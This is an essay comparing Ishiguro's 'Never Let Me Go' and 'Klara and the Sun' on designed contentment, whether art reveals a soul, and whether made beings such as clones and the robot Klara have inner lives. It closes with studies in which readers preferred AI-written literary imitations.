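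In his Nobel lecture of December 2017, Ishiguro warned that gene editing, artificial intelligence and robotics could help create "savage meritocracies" that would "resemble apartheid". He also expected these technologies to bring life-saving benefits, and feared mass unemployment, even among the professional elite. He told The Irish Times that he was already deep into "Klara and the Sun" when the prize came, so the novel can hardly have grown out of the lecture. He also told the paper that he couldn't see how anyone would confine the gene-editing tool Crispr to curing illness.

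Josie's father, an engineer, is one of the unemployed professionals. Machines have taken over his work, and people say he has been "substituted". Bennett lists "substitutions", "lifted", "interaction meetings" and "slow fade" as the later novel's counterparts to "completing" and "normals", the clones' word for people who are not clones. This mild vocabulary describes what happens to clones in Kathy's England, and it extends to children and their parents in Josie's America.

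### What happens to Klara

In *Author Kazuo Ishiguro Explores Love, Loneliness And Connection*, a 2021 NPR interview published by Iowa Public Radio, Ari Shapiro asked Ishiguro why he keeps returning to class. Ishiguro said he was more interested in hierarchies, or caste systems, and liked to look at people who don't quite perceive the system they are in. He had thought since "The Remains of the Day", his novel about a butler, that nearly all of us are like servants. He said the humans in Josie's house don't know where Klara fits in the hierarchy, because she might be a servant, a guest, another child or a vacuum cleaner.

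He was echoing Rick's mother, Helen, who asks Klara on her first visit whether she is a guest or whether to treat her "like a vacuum cleaner". Helen is more awkward than unkind, but some of the lifted children are worse. At a gathering in Josie's house, a few boys want to throw Klara across the room to see whether she lands on her feet, and Josie, anxious to fit in, doesn't defend her. Outside a theatre, a woman complains that machines have taken people's jobs and now want their seats. The clones never meet this kind of hostility because the public hardly ever sees them, whereas Klara lives among the people she serves and has to put up with their moods.

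As Josie gets better and has friends to stay, Klara cheerfully moves into a storage room to be out of the way. When Josie leaves for college, she hugs Klara, tells her she has been great, and says Klara may not be there when she gets back. Josie's mother has already refused to let a scientist take Klara apart for research, saying that Klara deserves her "slow fade". Klara spends it in the yard.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says of Kathy and Klara that "both are designed to be wholly consumed by their users". This is literally true of Kathy but fits Klara less well. Josie's father shows Klara how to wreck the smoking machine with some of her own fluid, but she gives it up willingly, for a plan of her own, and survives the loss. She ends up in the yard without anyone needing to wish her harm, much as a toy might, because she was Josie's childhood companion and Josie has grown up.

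### Contentment by design

Even if Kathy and Klara are content, the obvious objection in Kathy's case is that the people who benefit from her contentment also produced it. Hoffman quotes Allen V. Manning, who was born into slavery in the United States and learned as a child that he was the property of a Baptist preacher. Manning said the preacher "had been taught that way, too, and we both believed it", and thought he could have lived and died a slave without ever objecting. Slavery was unjust even when he accepted it, which supports Fraser's warning that an absence of protest doesn't show an absence of injustice.

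Kathy is also less content than she appears. Students at the Cottages daydream about working in offices, and couples keep inventing deferrals. Tommy screams in a field. Ruth says becoming a donor felt right, then adds, in a line that Shmoop's *Dreams, Hopes, and Plans Quotes in Never Let Me Go* highlights, "it's what we're supposed to be doing, isn't it?" She seems to want someone to agree. If they had grown up in ordinary families, they would have expected to live to eighty, but Hailsham raised them not to expect that.

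This is harder to say about Klara. Marshall treats her as a further case of the same conditioning, with the norms written into her code, and notes that she also lacks information, since she learns from magazines and a shop window and has no internet access. But Ishiguro never explains how much of Klara's devotion was built into her. She isn't simply obedient. In the shop she discourages another girl who might have bought her, because she is waiting for Josie, and the manager reminds her that customers choose AFs and never the reverse. Still, she is waiting for a particular child to serve, and she never shows any sign of wanting a life without one.

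If her makers did build this in, they didn't suppress an earlier wish or prevent a freer Klara from existing, so one could conclude that they did her no wrong. Her satisfaction, if she really feels it, surely matters too, because a happy servant is better off than a miserable one. But it can't also count as her consent. Agreement normally justifies an arrangement because the person could have refused, whereas Klara's agreement would be evidence only that the design worked.

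The design also makes it easier for her owners to part with her. Josie can leave for college with a clear conscience because Klara doesn't mind being left behind. An AF that did mind would be much harder to leave in a yard, so a manufacturer would have a strong commercial reason not to build one.

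## Can a made being be shown to have a soul?

Miss Emily spent years trying to settle this question with children's paintings. When Kathy and Tommy visit Madame's house, they learn that Tommy's theory about the Gallery was half right. The guardians did believe that art shows what its maker is like inside, but they didn't use it to match couples. Miss Emily says they collected it "to prove you had souls at all". Kathy is shocked and asks why anyone had to prove that. Miss Emily finds her surprise touching and takes it as a sign that Hailsham succeeded.

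### The Gallery as proof

In the 1970s Miss Emily's movement showed the work at large events around the country, with cabinet ministers and bishops in the audience, and challenged them to look at it and still call the children less than human. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Only someone with a soul, in the sense of an inner life, can make art that reveals one.
2. Hailsham's students make such art.
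3. Hailsham's students therefore have souls.
4. Other clones would turn out the same if they had the same upbringing.
5. Children with souls should grow up in decent conditions, so clones should.

To condemn the donations as well, she would have had to add that nobody may take the organs of a child with a soul.

Even if a fine painting shows that its maker has a soul, a poor one isn't evidence either way. But Madame takes only the best pieces, so a child she passes over has no evidence to offer. As a small boy, Tommy paints an elephant so babyish that the other children laugh at him, and the teasing sets off his rages. Miss Lucy tells him it doesn't matter if he isn't creative, which helps him a good deal. Before she leaves Hailsham, she takes this back and tells him that his art is important, partly because it is "evidence".

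Tommy tries again at the Cottages with drawings of imaginary animals. Up close, Kathy sees tiny screws, wheels and tendons, as if she had taken the back off a radio, and it takes her a moment to see an animal. Yet she finds the creatures sweet and vulnerable, and Tommy worries about how they would protect themselves. When he draws them again years later as a donor, hoping for a deferral, she thinks they look laboured, almost as if he had copied them. If the drawings were a measure of his soul, he would have less of one at thirty than at nineteen.

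Tommy places this much hope in the drawings because of Miss Emily's stray remark about art. Sloane (2025), in *When We Were Humans*, argues that rumours in the novel gain significance through repetition and desperation. The belief about art and souls spreads in much the same way, and Tommy never thinks to ask whether it is true.

Nobody asks the people who receive the clones' organs to prove they have souls by submitting a painting. Ishiguro saw this irony early on. Parkes (2021), in *Ishiguro's "&lt;Strange&gt; Rubbish"*, found a note from January 2001 in Ishiguro's archive, in which he asks why people should fear clones when "most people don't have individuality anyway". Many of the ministers and bishops who judged the clones' art would have failed the same test.

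The children who pass the test gain a pleasant school, but they still donate their organs like other clones. Miss Emily is left with a house full of their pictures and large debts. *Art and Consolation in Kazuo Ishiguro's Never Let Me Go* (Bryan, 2024) connects the novel's "conflicted defence of the imagination" with Theresienstadt, the Nazi camp where prisoners painted, composed and put on operas. In 1944 the Nazis showed off this cultural life to Red Cross inspectors, and that autumn they sent most of the performers to Auschwitz. Miss Emily's exhibitions had a far kinder purpose, but her audiences could also admire the art and leave the donation system intact.

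In "Ishiguro's Inhuman Aesthetics" (2009), Shameem Black objects to the idea of art as a window on the soul. Black traces the idea to the Romantics and argues that the novel exposes it as a kind of extraction, similar to forced organ donation. Madame does choose the best of the children's work and take it away for a purpose they don't know. Black instead wants people to recognise what is mechanical, manufactured and copied in themselves, so that clones no longer have to live up to an ideal of the human. This removes an unfair test but doesn't provide a better one, because a clock is also mechanical and people have no obligations to it.

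### Kathy's own account

Readers of the novel have nearly three hundred pages of Kathy's narration as evidence, which Miss Emily's audiences lacked. An essay in Synapsis (2018), a health humanities journal, argues that her narrative reveals her inner state in a way that a painting on display cannot. Jacqueline Rose made a similar claim in a 2005 review, which Parkes discusses at length. Rose likened Kathy's account to early slave narratives and took Kathy's ability to tell it at all as "proof of her soul".

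Unlike former slaves, who often wrote to persuade free readers, Kathy talks to another clone, with remarks such as "I don't know how it was where you were". In notes that Parkes quotes, Ishiguro considered having her address a "norm", then decided to keep the story between clones so that everyone else would be "eavesdropping". Because she isn't making a case for herself to anyone who could help her, her story is better evidence of a soul than anything in the Gallery.

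Kathy's narration is also, at times, rather dull. Frank Kermode called her style "chatty" and thought the novel a failure by Ishiguro's own standards, and James Wood called her "flat as paper". Ishiguro worked hard for this effect. In his drafts, he added phrases such as "a complete waste of space" to the opening paragraph and changed "stay" to "hang around". Parkes thinks the changes make Kathy livelier but also more generic, because almost anyone in England at the time might have talked like that. Rose argues that a reader who loses patience with her, and starts to feel that she isn't quite a person, makes the same mistake as the public in the book. The American Interest comes close to this when it says of Kathy and her friends, "These clones are not human like us."

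Kathy's language becomes more beautiful as the story goes on. In a later draft, Ishiguro added the wind to the scene where she holds Tommy in the dark field. The wind returns on the last page, where she looks at rubbish caught on a barbed-wire fence and imagines that everything she has lost has washed up there. Parkes doubts that the change in her language shows the growth of a soul, because the last page is written in what Zadie Smith has called "lyrical realism", the standard style of the respectable literary novel, and Ishiguro may be imitating it on purpose. If so, Kathy's finest passage is a copy, and readers who weep at it are responding to a style they have learned to associate with depth.

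But this is a doubt about Kathy's originality, and she could be both unoriginal and heartbroken. Most people learn how to talk about grief from songs, films and other people. Parkes also shows that Ishiguro filled Miss Emily's big speech with stock phrases as he revised it, such as "the turning of the tide" and "keep afloat", and nobody concludes from them that Miss Emily has no inner life.

### Copying Josie

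In "Klara and the Sun" the soul in doubt belongs to a human child. Mr Capaldi, who is building a body in Josie's likeness, tells her mother that people of their generation cling to a belief that each person has something unreachable inside that can't be transferred, and that no such thing exists. Klara has been studying how Josie walks, talks and thinks. He says that once Klara is in the new body she will be Josie, and the mother will have every right to love her as before. The mother has already tried this out on a trip to a waterfall, where she asked Klara to speak as Josie and for a few minutes talked to her as if she were. But she has doubts, because Capaldi made a doll of Sal after Sal died, and it didn't comfort her.

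Josie's father asks Klara whether she believes in the human heart, in the poetic sense of what makes each person special and individual. He says she would surely have to learn Josie's heart as well in order to continue Josie. Klara compares the heart to a house with many rooms, which she could get to know one at a time. He objects that there might be rooms inside the rooms, and more inside those. She thinks there must still be an end to them. The father then admits that he hates Capaldi because he suspects Capaldi is right.

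Klara gives her final answer in the yard, where she tells the manager that Capaldi had searched in the wrong place. There was something very special, "but it wasn't inside Josie. It was inside those who loved her." She thinks she could have copied Josie accurately, but could never have reached what the mother, the father, Rick and the housekeeper felt for Josie.

In a 2021 interview with WIRED, Ishiguro said that people might come to see each other differently once they believed that data and algorithms could map a personality. He left open whether the soul is religious or "a set of things that can be reduced to algorithms". He was interested in "how irreplaceable is any one human", a question he thought people only really ask when they are about to lose somebody.

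Klara's answer suits that situation well. The mother loves a particular girl she has shared fourteen years with, and she would know that the girl had died, however good the copy was. The plan would do nothing for Josie, who would still be dead, though nobody in these conversations says much about that.

This answer works less well for other people. If what is special about a person lies in those who love them, a girl with no family or friends has nothing special about her, and a good copy could replace her without loss. That can't be right, because she would lose everything. The answer works better for Tommy, since Kathy loves him and no other donor could replace him for her. But the hospital needs only his organs, and her love gives it no reason to stop taking them.

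The clones also cast some doubt on Capaldi's plan, because they are already copies, and Kathy is plainly not the woman she was copied from. Capaldi could reply that a clone copies only the original's body, and that he means to reproduce everything else too.

Klara believes that what made Josie special was inside the people who loved her. By that rule, little would make Klara herself special, since Josie hugs her goodbye and goes to college. Yet Klara omits herself from the list of those who loved Josie, and most readers would include her. If she belongs there, some of what made Josie special was inside a machine, which must then be capable of love.

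Klara has answered a question about replacement, but in both novels "soul" also covers whether someone can be hurt and whether that matters. A replaceable being can still be hurt. A shop could replace one AF with another of the same model in an afternoon, and the first might still suffer in the yard.

### From clones to machines

Early in Klara's time with the family, the mother tells her that it must be nice sometimes to have no feelings. Klara answers that she believes she has many feelings, and that the more she observes, the more become available to her. The main dispute about the novels as books about artificial intelligence is whether readers should apply this exchange to real machines.

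People in both books deny that made beings have an inner life when it suits them. In "Never Let Me Go", the public does this to the clones to keep the cures their organs provide. Companies that sell AI systems, and customers who use them all day, have a similar reason to decide that a machine cannot be wronged, so their confidence deserves some suspicion. But the bias can also run the other way, because an AF (Artificial Friend) is sold as a friend and its manufacturer will want it to seem to have feelings.

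A motive for denial also doesn't show that the denial is false. It is obviously false for the clones, because they are biologically human. Kathy has the same kind of brain as her readers, so when she cries they have as much reason to believe she is sad as they would with anyone else. A machine that says it is sad might be sad, or it might have learned from human writing what people say at such moments. Parkes's worry about the last page gives little reason to doubt Kathy, but it would be a serious objection if a machine had produced the same page, because copying might fully explain it.

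The other difficulty is that Ishiguro gave Klara a mind by letting her narrate. She reports what she sees, hopes and fears, and a reader who believed none of it would have no story left. Josie's mother can judge Klara only by her behaviour, and anyone who deals with a real AI system is in the same position. The novel can make readers feel how bad it would be to be wrong about whether a made being has a soul, but it can't help them find out whether one does.

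Ungureanu and Maleeva (2025), in *Bioengineering, AI Spirituality, and Environmental Crisis*, call "Klara and the Sun" an "ustopia", Margaret Atwood's word for a mixture of utopia and dystopia, and find an unresolved tension in its near future. The "AI spirituality" of their title fits Klara well, since she prays while the humans around her wonder whether people have souls. Her prayers are more touching than any of Capaldi's arguments, but they are evidence about real machines only if a machine couldn't have learned to pray from us.

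In an interview with WIRED, Ishiguro raised concerns about jobs, human oversight, and prejudices that might be locked inside "black boxes" that nobody can unpack. He did not ask whether people might mistreat the machines.

### A program that could write a novel

Ishiguro asked whether a program could write a novel that made people cry, a question he had discussed in several conversations with Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He told WIRED that if an "AlphaTolstoy" could make him laugh and cry and see the world differently, it would understand human emotions well enough to run a political campaign. He didn't seem offended by the idea. Stewart (2021), in *Kazuo Ishiguro on His New Novel 'Klara and the Sun'*, quotes him as expecting that AI might produce "a new kind of literature", as modernism once did, because it sees things differently.

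This is close to Miss Emily's first premise, but she took art as proof that its maker has feelings, whereas Ishiguro took it as a sign that the program understands other people's feelings. The program could do that without having feelings itself, just as a con man can understand grief without sharing it.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) have since tested part of this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words, and gave three AI models the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, without knowing which were by AI, and made 10,920 judgements in all. No writer judged their own work.

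When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the trained writers strongly preferred the human versions, by odds of nearly eight to one on quality, while the general readers already leaned towards the machine versions. The researchers then trained separate versions of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, including Ishiguro, so the training data presumably included "Never Let Me Go" and "Klara and the Sun". This time the trained writers chose the machine's passage about 58% of the time on quality and 74% on closeness to the author's style. For general readers the figures were 70% and 80%.

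Writing the test passages was a narrower task than writing a novel. Each passage followed a detailed summary of something the real author had written, so a human had already supplied the events and much of the thought. The human competitors were imitating someone else, which isn't how they would write at their best. On the other hand, the models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's.

Even so, the result seriously undermines the Gallery's premise that art can reveal a soul. Trained judges preferred GPT-4o's writing to human writing, though its inner life is in doubt. Either GPT-4o has a soul, which hardly anyone would conclude from a few hundred words of imitation, or people can't infer a soul from the quality of the art. Telling readers who wrote a story may not change their response much. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference between ratings of stories labelled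 as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled, although those labelled as human scored slightly higher on average.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that when 21 of the writers learned that they had preferred machine-written passages, many lost confidence in their own taste, and some came to believe that the purpose of writing lay in process and intention instead of quality. Those writers could be accused of changing the test because a machine had passed it, but they have a point, because how someone made a thing can be evidence about the maker even when the thing itself isn't. Kathy learns something about Tommy from his drawings of animals because she knows that he drew them in private and worried about the animals' safety.

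The process is much harder to see in a machine. Capaldi tells Klara that people have grown afraid of AFs because they can't follow what goes on inside them. He wants to take her apart for that reason. Klara seems willing to help, but the mother refuses.
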